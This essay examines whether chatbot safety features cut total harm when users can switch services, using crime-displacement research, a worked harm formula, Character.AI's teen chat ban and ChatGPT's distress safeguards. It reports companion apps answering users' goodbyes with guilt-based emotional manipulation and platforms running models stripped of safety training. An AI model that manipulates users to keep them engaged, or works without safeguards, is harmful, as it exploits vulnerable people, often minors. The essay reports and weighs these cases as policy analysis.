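# Do safety features in one AI product reduce total harm when users can switch to another?

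## The displacement argument and what decides it

When a company makes one product safer, some people who used it for something harmful may switch to another product or method to do the same thing. This is called displacement. Criminologists have argued about it since the 1970s, mostly over locks, cameras and police patrols. The same argument now comes up in disputes over AI chatbots, where users can often switch to a free alternative within a minute.

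A safety feature is any change to a product meant to reduce harm from its use, from a gentler default answer to a ban on some users. Some features are much more likely than others to make people leave. A safer default changes what users get but lets them keep using the product. For example, a chatbot might still talk with someone about self-harm but decline to describe methods. A hard block removes a use entirely or excludes a group of users, as when a service closes its chats to everyone under 18.

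### Two views of the person who meets a restriction

The debate over the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill, shows the displacement argument in its strongest form. The bill would bar minors from companion chatbots, which are designed for an ongoing personal, romantic or role-play relationship. In the Washington Examiner's *False GUARD* (2026), Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a policy group that opposes the bill, argues that only responsible American companies would comply, so the ban would shut teenagers out of the safest systems. Foreign services beyond the reach of US law, unmoderated open models and fly-by-night platforms would stay accessible and become more attractive as a result. If Barkley is right, the ban would be worse than ineffective, because it would send the people it was meant to protect to services with fewer protections.

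*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes a similar case about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. If governments restrict access and offer no supervised alternative, Gomes expects demand to go to informal tools and to providers outside Western regulation. Little of this activity could then be audited, although some of it could be before the restriction. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is decent evidence that some employees break such rules, but the survey doesn't measure how many obey them, and an employee who uses a prohibited chatbot at work has broken the rule without switching to a worse product.

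The opposing claim is that many people have no fixed plan to find something harmful. They take what the product in front of them offers, and if the harmful thing stops being easy to get, they do something else. *The Evidence on Displacement*, part of a guide for US police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives examples from petty theft. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security. Hotel guests who pocket small items will not look for another hotel where the alarm clocks aren't fastened down.

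These are claims about behaviour, and evidence can settle them case by case. They differ from the moral claim that a supplier does no wrong if someone else would supply the same thing anyway. They also differ from marginal risk, which is the risk a product adds beyond what is already available. Some developers use marginal risk as a test for what to release.

### What criminologists found

Both views come from a long dispute over situational crime prevention, the practice of making crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to change the people who commit them. Barnes writes in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement* that Reppetto brought the term "displacement" into criminology in 1976 without fully defining it. Barnes splits the objection into two claims, that displacement is inevitable and that it is bad. The first rests on a "hydraulic" picture of offenders, in which a person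 under pressure to commit crime will find another outlet when one closes.

Defenders of situational prevention replied that offenders make choices. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, based this reply on "choice-structuring properties", roughly the features of a crime that make it suit one person and not another. On this account, a thief who loses one opportunity will take up another only if it offers similar rewards for similar effort and skill. Barnes later found hardly any living critics who pressed the displacement objection, and noticed that supporters of prevention were writing both the objection and the replies.

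*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), the best-known count, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention projects. The evaluations included about 570 checks for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime also fell in places or at times that the project had not covered, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing breaks the figures down by form.

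| Form | What the offender changes | Checks | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | Kind of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | Type of target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The totals are nearly tied only because of the first row. In the other four rows combined, displacement outnumbers diffusion by 84 checks to 52. This matters for online products because switching apps looks more like changing target or method than moving to the next neighbourhood.

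The 26% counts instances of displacement regardless of size, so a project that displaced a twentieth of the crime counts the same as one that displaced nearly all of it. It is therefore not a displacement share, the fraction of the affected use that moves elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* adds that the coders recorded anything "consistent with" displacement, and that many of the studies had designs too weak for a confident verdict. Only 13 studies allowed a comparison between the amount of crime displaced and the gain from the project. In those, when crime moved to other places, the amount was on average smaller than the gain.

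Later reviews reach similar conclusions about measures aimed at places but are less reassuring about displacement more broadly. In *Crime, place, policy, and politics*, Abt, Wilson and colleagues (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular locations, such as extra patrols, street lighting and cameras. They concluded that these measures do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas, which tend to benefit instead. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from the British security research centre CREST, covered studies up to March 2021 and found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 that looked for it, or 55%. This is higher than Guerette and Bowers's 26% partly because CREST counted each study that showed any form of displacement, while Guerette and Bowers counted each check. CREST also reports diffusion in 30 of 33 studies, a rate high enough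 to suggest that researchers mostly wrote about diffusion when they had already seen it.

All of these counts probably miss some displacement, because offenders may move to a jurisdiction that gives researchers no data or to offences that few victims report. Barnes adds that evaluators tend to study programmes that worked, and journals tend to publish those studies. Barnes also quotes an earlier review by Barr and Pease, which argues that research can never rule out total displacement because the missing crime may have moved somewhere nobody looked. So displacement has not always cancelled the benefit where researchers have measured it, but their findings provide no general rate to apply to a chatbot.

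### Who moves, and where to

The studies are more useful as a guide to when displacement happens. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says it depends on the offender's motivation, their familiarity with other targets or methods, and whether other opportunities are close by. People with an addiction or a criminal career tend to look for a substitute, while opportunists tend to give up. *Step 12* of the center's manual for crime analysts recommends predicting displacement by asking which change would be easiest for the offender to make.

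That manual has an example of each outcome. When New York police sent narcotics teams into several neighbourhoods in the early 1990s, dealers moved their sales from the kerb to the foyers of apartment buildings. The sellers were committed and had an obvious alternative a few steps away. In Finsbury Park in London, street closures and heavier policing broke up a street prostitution market, and researchers found little sign that the women had moved to other areas. Many had seen the work as a fairly easy way to make money, and many seem to have given it up. This second outcome is cessation, meaning use that ends and is not replaced by similar use elsewhere. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a briefing from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), describes cessation as a common result and predicts that many offenders will give up when they lose an easy target.

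The closest parallel to a safety feature on a single product is an English rule that required steering column locks on all new cars from January 1971 but not on older ones, which let researchers compare the two groups. *Displacement*, Hesseling's 1994 review of 55 studies, reports that the proportion of new cars stolen fell to about a third of its earlier level, while the risk to older cars almost doubled. The researchers who studied the locks concluded that displacement to unprotected cars had offset the benefit.

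In Germany, motorcycle thefts fell after police began fining riders without helmets in 1980, because a thief who had not brought a helmet stood out. Car thefts rose only slightly, and bicycle thefts fell markedly. The helmet rule covered every motorcycle, so the nearest substitute was a different kind of vehicle, whereas a car thief in 1971 could switch to an older car parked nearby.

*Step 12* summarises Hesseling's review as finding no case in which the displaced crime equalled the crime prevented. The steering lock evidence and another study in the same review are hard to reconcile with that summary. The other study examined extra police in a New York precinct, and its author concluded that displacement to a neighbouring area had offset the reduction in crime.

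On these criteria, AI products look fairly prone to displacement. Rival chatbots work in much the same way, so users need no new skills to switch, and distance is hardly an obstacle. How motivated users are is unknown. Someone with a months-long attachment to one companion character may be more like the committed offender, while someone who typed a dark question on impulse may be more like the casual shoplifter.

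When people switch products, where they go matters as much as how many go. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* calls displacement benign when the displaced crime does less harm than the original, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and malign when it does more. For products, the corresponding measure is relative harm, which is harm per use at the destination divided by harm per use at the original product before the change. A value above 1 means that people have moved to a product that does more harm per use than the original did. CREST notes that studies seldom report how the harm displaced compares with the harm prevented.

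### Counting who stays, stops and moves

A short formula puts these pieces together. After a safety feature arrives, each affected use goes one of three ways: the person stays with the product, stops, or moves to another product or method. Let h be the harm per use before the change. Afterwards it is h1 for those who stay, h0 for those who stop and h2 for those who move. Then:

change in total harm = stay × (h1 − h) + stop × (h0 − h) + move × (h2 − h)

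Stay, stop and move are numbers of uses. The displacement share is move divided by the sum of all three, and relative harm is h2 divided by h.

The following numbers are invented to show how the sum behaves. Suppose there are 1,000 uses, each with a harm of h = 10 on some scale, for a starting total of 10,000. The harm per use becomes 4 for people who stay, zero for those who stop, and 15 for those who move to another product, a relative harm of 1.5. Most people stay under a safer default, but nobody can stay under a hard block, and most move.

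| | Safer default: uses | Change in harm | Hard block: uses | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay (h1 = 4) | 800 | −4,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop (h0 = 0) | 100 | −1,000 | 200 | −2,000 |
| Move (h2 = 15) | 100 | +500 | 800 | +4,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | −5,300 (−53%) | 1,000 | +2,000 (+20%) |

The safer default cuts total harm by 53%, and the hard block raises it by 20%. To find the point at which the block does neither good nor harm, write d for the displacement share. A fraction d of uses moves and gains 5 units of harm each, while the remaining 1 − d stops and loses 10 each. Setting the sum to zero gives:

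5d − 10(1 − d) = 0, so 15d = 10 and d = 2/3

The block reduces total harm if fewer than two thirds of uses move, and increases it if more do. In general, the break-even share for a hard block is (h − h0) / (h2 − h0). When h0 is zero, this share is 1 divided by the relative harm, so a block breaks even when half the uses move to a destination that is twice as harmful. If the destination is no more harmful than the original, the block cannot raise total harm, no matter how many uses move.

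Hard blocks are not inherently worse than safer defaults. If the same 100 uses moved as under the safer default, the block would cut harm by 85%, because the other 900 uses would end rather than become milder. The block beats the safer default's 53% reduction whenever fewer than about 31% of uses move. The safer default wins in this example only because it drives fewer people away, and whether real defaults do that is an empirical question.

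Some users circumvent the restriction, for example by giving a false birth date, and keep using the original product. They count as staying, but the harm to them may not have fallen at all. If 200 of the 800 who stay under the safer default continue at the old harm of 10, the average h1 rises from 4 to 5.5 and the total cut in harm shrinks from 53% to 41%. Under a hard block, circumvention can be less harmful than switching. In this example, a teenager who lies about their age and stays at a harm of 10 is better off than one who leaves for a product at 15, unless the false age also switches off protections meant for minors.

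The formula also assumes that everyone starts with the same harm. The crime studies suggest that the most motivated people are the most likely to move, and they may well be the people the product was harming most. If so, each group needs its own h, and a small displacement share can account for a large part of the harm. The harm at the destination, h2, also depends on how much people use the new product. If someone spends twice as long there as they did on the old one, their h2 roughly doubles.

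### When stopping has a cost

The example sets h0 to zero, which assumes that a person who stops using a product suffers no further harm. This is reasonable for a car that isn't stolen or an abusive image that isn't made, but doubtful for a product that also helped the person. A lonely teenager who gives up a companion chatbot may still be lonely and have one fewer place to talk, so h0 should include any harm from losing that help. For a fair comparison, h must also be a net figure, with the product's help subtracted from its harm.

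Opponents of the GUARD Act rely on this point. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that minors use companions for advice, emotional support and practice in social skills. R Street's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* cites a Pew survey in which more American teenagers said that chatbots had a positive effect on their lives than a negative one. Human Progress' *What if AI chatbots are saving lives* (2026) goes further and suggests that a ban may cut some young people off from a way of getting help. All three pieces are advocacy, and the Pew survey measures teenagers' own opinions of chatbots in general, not what happens when a heavy companion user stops. The evidence makes it unsafe to assume that such a user loses nothing, but it isn't enough to estimate the loss.

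If h0 is 3 in the invented example and everything else stays the same, the safer default cuts harm by 50% instead of 53%. The change is small because few people stop. The hard block raises harm by 26% instead of 20%, and its break-even displacement share drops from 67% to 58%. If h0 were above 10, people would be worse off without the product than with it, and the block would raise total harm even if nobody switched to another product.

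## Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI is a companion chatbot service whose users create and share their own characters. In late 2025 it stopped letting minors have open-ended chats with these characters. The ban is a direct test of the displacement argument because the teenagers it blocked could quickly find dozens of similar services online.

### What changed in November 2025

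*Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reported the announcement on 29 October. The company limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day and planned to lower the limit until access ended by 25 November. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* reported that the phase-out began in the United States on 24 November and then spread to other countries.

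The company said it was responding partly to regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in these chats. The US Federal Trade Commission was examining seven chatbot companies at the time, and several families were suing Character.AI. One suit concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide minutes after talking to one of the company's characters. Safety and legal self-protection are hard to separate as motives, because the legal risk came from the alleged harm.

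Character.AI first tried safer defaults. On the day Setzer's family sued in October 2024, it introduced changes meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. By mid-2025 under-18s had their own version of the product, with stricter filters, fewer characters and a notice after an hour of use. This description comes from *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, on what four companion services told it about their safeguards.

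Character.AI replaced open-ended chat for minors with a feature called Stories. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025) describes it as a choose-your-own-adventure format in which teenagers pick characters and a genre, then make choices during the story. A complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General points out that minors could still use the rest of the service. A teenager who switched from chat to Stories therefore counts as staying on Character.AI, presumably with less harm per use. There is no public data on how many teenagers did this.

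### Where the teenagers went

After the ban, teenagers filled Reddit threads with requests for alternatives, and small developers went there to recruit them as users. The best account of this is The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), which draws on interviews with four people who had built companion or role-play services.

Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, said people were leaving Character.AI and that he was "totally trying to capitalise on it". He said his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. Noé Campo, who runs Seewa AI alone from Paris, keeps a list of more than 40 Reddit pages where he can promote it. Minh Luong said users from Character.AI communities came to his platform, OpenCharacter, "almost immediately", and that he gained the first 10,000 by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers.

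These accounts are good evidence that some people moved, because the developers had no obvious reason to invent the source of their users and their descriptions of recruitment agree. But their sites are small compared with Character.AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) puts Character.AI at more than 20 million monthly users. The Hungarian site Képernyőidő reports in *Csődbe ment a Character.AI* (2026) that Americans who gave their age as under 18 had created more than 2.1 million accounts by March 2025.

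| Service | Size | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | More than 20 million | Monthly users of all ages, before the ban |
| Character.AI, US minors | More than 2.1 million | Accounts created by March 2025, self-declared age |
| OpenCharacter | 100,000 | Users of all ages, as claimed by its developer |
| Seewa AI | Nearly 400 | Users of all ages |

Even if every user of OpenCharacter and Seewa AI were an American minor who had left Character.AI, together they would equal about 5% of those 2.1 million accounts. This isn't an estimate of the displacement share, mainly because the Bureau says some users turned to "the big uncensored alternatives", and nobody has counted those users. Many users of the two smaller sites are probably adults, and some may have joined before the ban, which would make the two sites' true contribution smaller. But the 2.1 million also includes abandoned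 accounts, so the number of active teenagers was lower and the percentage could be higher.

Recruitment stories also leave out teenagers who gave up chatbots, started using Character.AI's Stories feature or lied about their age. A reporter who interviews developers will hear about the teenagers who joined their apps, because those are the ones the developers can count.

Some of the movement also began before the ban. *Character Flaws*, a study by the network analysis company Graphika, examined popular posts in eight chatbot communities on Reddit between August 2024 and January 2025. Recommendations of platforms with fewer restrictions were already one of the five main themes, and one of the communities was called CharacterAIrunaways. Some people who left after November 2025 would probably have left even without the ban.

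### The missing displacement share

The available traffic figures don't settle the question. In *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, Jones cites about 184 million monthly visits to Character.AI's website around the time of the ban. The Bureau cites an analysis of 110 companion sites that estimates between 46 and 91 million UK visits a month. Neither figure separates minors from adults or compares the months before and after the change.

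In the most useful survey, Australia's eSafety asked 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in 2026 which AI companions they had ever used. It found that 5% had used Character.AI, about 1% Chai, 0.4% Chub AI and 0.3% Nomi. If everyone who had tried one of the three rivals had come from Character.AI, they would amount to about a third of its users in the survey, which is a rough upper limit on switching to those services. The real share was probably well below that, because "ever used" includes children who tried a rival before the ban or alongside Character.AI.

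This ceiling covers only three destinations and is based on about 100 children who had used Character.AI. Australia is also an unusual place to look for displacement, because Chub AI had blocked Australian users by then and Chai ended free access there in March 2026. Character.AI removed chat for Australian minors only in early 2026, so some children may have answered before they had much time to switch.

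Some teenagers are also likely to switch to general assistants. In the same survey, 79% of children had used an AI assistant or companion, and 22% of those users had chatted with one about feelings or challenges in their lives. A teenager who took those conversations to ChatGPT would have different safeguards from one who took them to Chub AI.

Academic studies since the ban describe attachment and distress in detail but don't follow individuals from one service to another. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, used three language models to sort 5,504 Reddit posts about AI companions by topic. One category, with 955 posts (17%), covered moving between services but also changes in a bot's memory and personality. The sample had no date limit, and the percentage counts posts rather than people.

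Measuring how much of the lost chat time moved to rivals, and how much disappeared, would require data on the same teenagers before and after they lost access. A panel that recorded minutes on each app, with the consent of teenagers and parents, could provide it. Because the rollout was staggered, researchers could also compare American minors in December 2025 with minors in countries where chat was still open, or users just under 18 with users just over 18. Character.AI's own records could show how many affected accounts moved to Stories, became inactive or returned with a new birth date, but not what happened on other services.

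### Safeguards at the other services

How much harm displaced teenagers face depends on the protections in the products they switch to. In October 2025, eSafety sent formal notices to Character.AI and three rivals, asking about July to September. The answers therefore describe Character.AI just before the ban, which is the right baseline for judging a move to a rival.

| Safeguard, July to September 2025 | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
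|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust age checks | No | No | No | No |
| Directs users to help when a prompt mentions self-harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Searches all its models for safety failures | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Response to a user below its minimum age | Ban or suspension | None | Ban or suspension | Ban or suspension |

A teenager who moved from Character.AI to any of the other three would have lost the referral to help for self-harm. Chub AI did not detect self-harm prompts at all. Before it withdrew from Australia on 1 October 2025, it also told Australians searching for some companions to use a VPN, which hides a user's location.

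Graphika found a similar gap in sexual content. In early 2025 it identified 7,140 chatbots on Chub AI labelled as sexualised girls under 18, plus about 4,000 other underage characters for sexual role-play. It found more than 100 instances on the other four platforms it examined, which included Character.AI.

The small sites add a privacy risk. Seewa AI told users that their conversations were encrypted and private, but Campo could read all of them. Users had also uploaded photos, and the site had tagged about a third of them as "intimate". Luong also read users' chats. OpenCharacter let people connect models that had been stripped of their safety training. Many of the platforms the Bureau reviewed required at most a ticked box as proof of age.

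But Character.AI was not safe to begin with. It had 37 trust and safety staff for more than 20 million monthly users, or about one for every 540,000. Graphika found that when people in eating-disorder and self-harm communities shared advice on harmful chatbots, they mainly discussed Character.AI. One character Graphika tested there, a weight-loss "buddy", recognized the eating-disorder community's slang. The Bureau also cites research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School on 1,200 goodbyes across six popular companion apps, including Character.AI and Chai. The apps responded to 37.4% of the goodbyes with some form of emotional manipulation, such as an appeal to guilt.

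Relative harm at services like Chub AI was therefore probably above 1, at least for a teenager at risk of self-harm, but the evidence doesn't show how far above. eSafety collected companies' own accounts of their safeguards and Graphika counted characters, but neither measured injuries or distress per user. Luong said the average OpenCharacter user spent about 30 minutes a day there, while Blake and colleagues cite a company figure of 75 minutes for Character.AI. If displaced teenagers also chatted less after moving, the shorter use would offset part of the extra risk per minute.

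If the services users moved to were twice as harmful per use, and stopping did users no harm, the ban would leave total harm unchanged when half of the affected use moved. With 2.1 million American accounts as a rough base, that is equivalent to just over a million accounts. The sites in the Bureau's investigation are far too small to have taken in that many, so the case against the ban depends on what happened at the larger uncensored platforms.

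### What teenagers lost, and how some could stay

The assumption that users lose nothing by stopping is doubtful here. Blake and colleagues analysed discussions by 4,172 people in Character.AI's official community on Discord, a chat platform, and found that half of the most engaged were aged 13 to 17. Some used characters to calm themselves or cope with difficult feelings. Others wrote stories with them, tested the limits of the technology or explored who they were. Most had created their own characters, and a ban on chat took away the main way to use them.

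*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) studied 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely to come from teenagers. The posts described comfort, recognition and practice for relationships, but also dependence and disrupted schoolwork and social lives. Some users reported grief or distress when a platform changed or went down, even though they knew the companion was artificial. The researchers searched for signs of attachment and overuse, so their sample can't show how common these reactions were among all teenagers.

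Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step", but she also told Fortune that the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent. Her concern suggests a gradual exit with support, which would keep the ban while reducing the harm to those who stop. The company did taper chat time, but over less than four weeks.

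Teenagers could also try to keep their access by entering a fake date of birth when Character.AI asked for one, which Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned parents was easy to do. To prevent this, the company planned to check ages with its own age-estimation model and outside tools such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother, called that plan "meaningless without transparency" about how it would work, in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

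Character.AI gave adults looser filters and a wider choice of characters, so a 15-year-old who got around the ban by claiming to be 18 could keep chatting, but with less protection than before the ban. Harm per use may have gone up for that user even though they stayed on the same product.

No source gives a reliable circumvention rate. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) cites company filings for roughly 12 million monthly users, "including at least 2 million kids". If this describes October 2026, many minors were still on the service, either using Stories or giving false ages. But the 2 million figure is so close to the 2.1 million accounts from March 2025 that it may repeat the older count.

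### Replika's reversal in 2023

Users of Replika, an app built around a single long-term companion, had already lost part of that relationship in February 2023, when the company ended erotic role-play after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. Fabes recounts that users flooded Reddit with posts about grief and betrayal, and that moderators of the Replika community posted suicide prevention resources. The company's chief executive later acknowledged that users' companions had lost their personalities. Within weeks, the company began restoring what it had removed.

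Switching companion apps isn't always easy. Another app could offer Replika's users erotic role-play, but not the same companion with the same shared history. Strongly attached users may therefore search harder for a replacement but find each one less satisfying. Some may stay and demand the old version back, as Replika's users did. If a company reverses a safety feature after a few weeks, the feature can cause the distress of a sudden change and provide little lasting protection.

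### Safety and cost in the 2026 changes

Character.AI made another round of unpopular changes in 2026, this time affecting adults too. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes hundreds of complaints on the main Character.AI subreddit and five other communities devoted to finding alternatives or resisting the changes. 404 Media attributes the changes to poor economics and tighter regulation, though most of them fit one cause better than the other.

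| Change | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Age verification | Safety and regulation |
| New content filters | Safety and regulation |
| Tighter usage limits for free users | Cost |
| More advertising | Revenue |
| Several older models replaced by one set, PipSqueak 2 | Probably cost |

Character.AI's bankruptcy papers show that it spent more on computing than it earned. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites figures that 404 Media took from a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025, and $56.1 million from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Adams said the company had cut costs by moving to cheaper processors and by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own.

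That last saving makes cost the most likely reason for the model change, though the declaration as reported doesn't mention PipSqueak 2. Users who called the new model "lobotomized" complained about bland writing and weak dialogue, which a cheaper model could produce without any new safety rule. Advertising had begun in mid-2025, before the company announced the ban on teenage chat.

Character.AI's monthly audience appears to have fallen from more than 20 million to roughly 12 million, but the whole decline should not be treated as evidence of displacement. Minors with declared ages could explain only part of it, even if every one of them had left. Adults had many reasons to leave that were unrelated to safety, including advertisements and worse writing, and people who left for those reasons should not count towards a safety feature's displacement share.

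Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company partly blamed legal costs but described a business that was unsustainable even without them. KQED reports that 46 states and territories were investigating the company and that potential investors were worried about litigation. The legal costs arose largely from alleged harm to users, so they don't show that protecting teenagers bankrupted the company.

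In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running, and expected the sale process to end by early December. If it received no suitable bid, it would close the service, and the adults who still chat there would also have to stop or switch to another product.

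## ChatGPT's safeguards for users in distress

Character.AI barred teenagers from open-ended chat. OpenAI instead let people in distress keep talking to ChatGPT but made its default responses to them safer. ChatGPT is the most widely used chatbot, so even a rare kind of conversation involves many people.

### What OpenAI changed

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this meant over a million people a week (Çelebi, 2025, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*). OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that the estimate could change significantly.

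On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, after working with more than 170 clinicians. It published several measures of the improvement in the model's responses about suicide and self-harm. The last two rows of the table below come from its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Measure | Compared with | Result | Fewer poor answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | August version of GPT-5 | Not given | 65% |
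| Clinicians' ratings of hard cases | GPT-4o, an older model | Not given | 52% |
| Automated test, over 1,000 hard cases | August version of GPT-5 | 77% to 91% acceptable | 61% |
| Automated test, self-harm intent | August version of GPT-5 | 87% to 93% acceptable | 47% |
| Automated test, self-harm instructions | August version of GPT-5 | 81% to 89% acceptable | 44% |

A poor answer here is any reply that fell short of OpenAI's own standard, whether dangerous or merely inadequate. OpenAI didn't publish the rate of poor answers in ordinary use, so the 65% can't be converted into a number of people. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, every measure shows a drop of roughly half, so ChatGPT's answers very likely did improve. The measures assess only the replies and don't track what happened to the people who read them.

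A second safeguard began a month earlier. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI was beginning to route messages that show acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. The switch lasts only for the message that triggers it, and users cannot turn it off.

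Routing works only if the system detects the distress. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its filters had sometimes let content through because they rated it as less serious than it was. It also said it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations.

OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as voice and memory. OpenAI can also alert the parent to some high-risk conversations. Teenagers can unlink their accounts, but their parents find out, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. The company also announced a version of ChatGPT for under-18s that would block sexual content and might involve the police in rare cases of acute distress, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it is rolling out new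 safety measures for ChatGPT users* reported.

In August 2026 OpenAI combined and extended these protections in ChatGPT for Teens, which uses the same app with different settings. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. These settings include stricter limits on self-harm and eating-disorder content, reminders to take breaks, study tools, and parental alerts about eating disorders. ChatGPT is also not supposed to use romantic language with teenagers or imply that it has feelings.

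### What held and what failed in an outside test

Common Sense Media, a US group that rates technology for families, tested the new version through its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the August launch and half after. It rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

Some of ChatGPT's protections worked. It generally refused to give self-harm methods or eating-restriction plans, and it refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play. Clinical reviewers judged much of its crisis advice to be sound, and in some areas better than before the launch.

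ChatGPT was less reliable at directing teenagers to help. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource, and testers sent these prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| What the answer did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
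| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts out of 201, so it could easily be chance. Hotline referrals fell more, mostly on prompts about depression, mood, mania and psychosis. For suicide and self-harm, the share of answers naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, while the share offering any resource stayed at 88%, still below the institute's 95% threshold.

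ChatGPT also asked questions much less often. Before the launch, almost all its answers to these 201 prompts included at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% did. This may be the most worrying result, because teenagers who aren't asked are less likely to reveal how urgent their situation is.

The parental alerts performed worst. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for a few minutes to an hour, but no alert arrived. The institute received four alerts in total, all on accounts it had been testing for weeks. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious message, and the two after the launch came within an hour.

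OpenAI disputes these findings. It told Axios that many of the alert tests took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion but didn't publish how many accounts were in each group, so the test shows that alerts can fail, but not how often they fail on a fully linked account.

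The two sides also disagree about teenagers who claim to be adults. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, and told ChatGPT outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teen version. OpenAI says its age prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to show that age prediction never works. But even if age prediction works as intended, a teenager in crisis could go two weeks without the full protections.

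The before-and-after comparison also has weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, and the Youth AI Safety Institute did not check how often its testers agreed on scores. OpenAI says its own larger dataset shows an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the period. That doesn't necessarily contradict the institute, because the total number of hotline messages can rise while the share of crisis answers that include one falls. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that some of the institute's funding comes from makers of products it evaluates.

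An alert that never arrives doesn't help the teenager who stays, so it has no benefit to weigh against displacement. It may even do harm if parents pay less attention because they expect a warning. The refusals to provide methods or sexual role-play did work in the test, and teenagers could lose that benefit if they moved to a product that doesn't refuse.

### The same crisis on other products

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRROR-Eval, a test that compares how different chatbots treat the same person in a suicidal crisis. Most of the team works for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

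The researchers wrote six fictional users, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each appeared at two stages of crisis, thinking about suicide without a plan and explicitly planning it. A language model played the user in 20-turn conversations with the public version of each chatbot. The researchers tested eight configurations: three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader), the companion app Replika, and four general assistants. They ran ten conversations for every combination of configuration, user and stage, for a total of 960.

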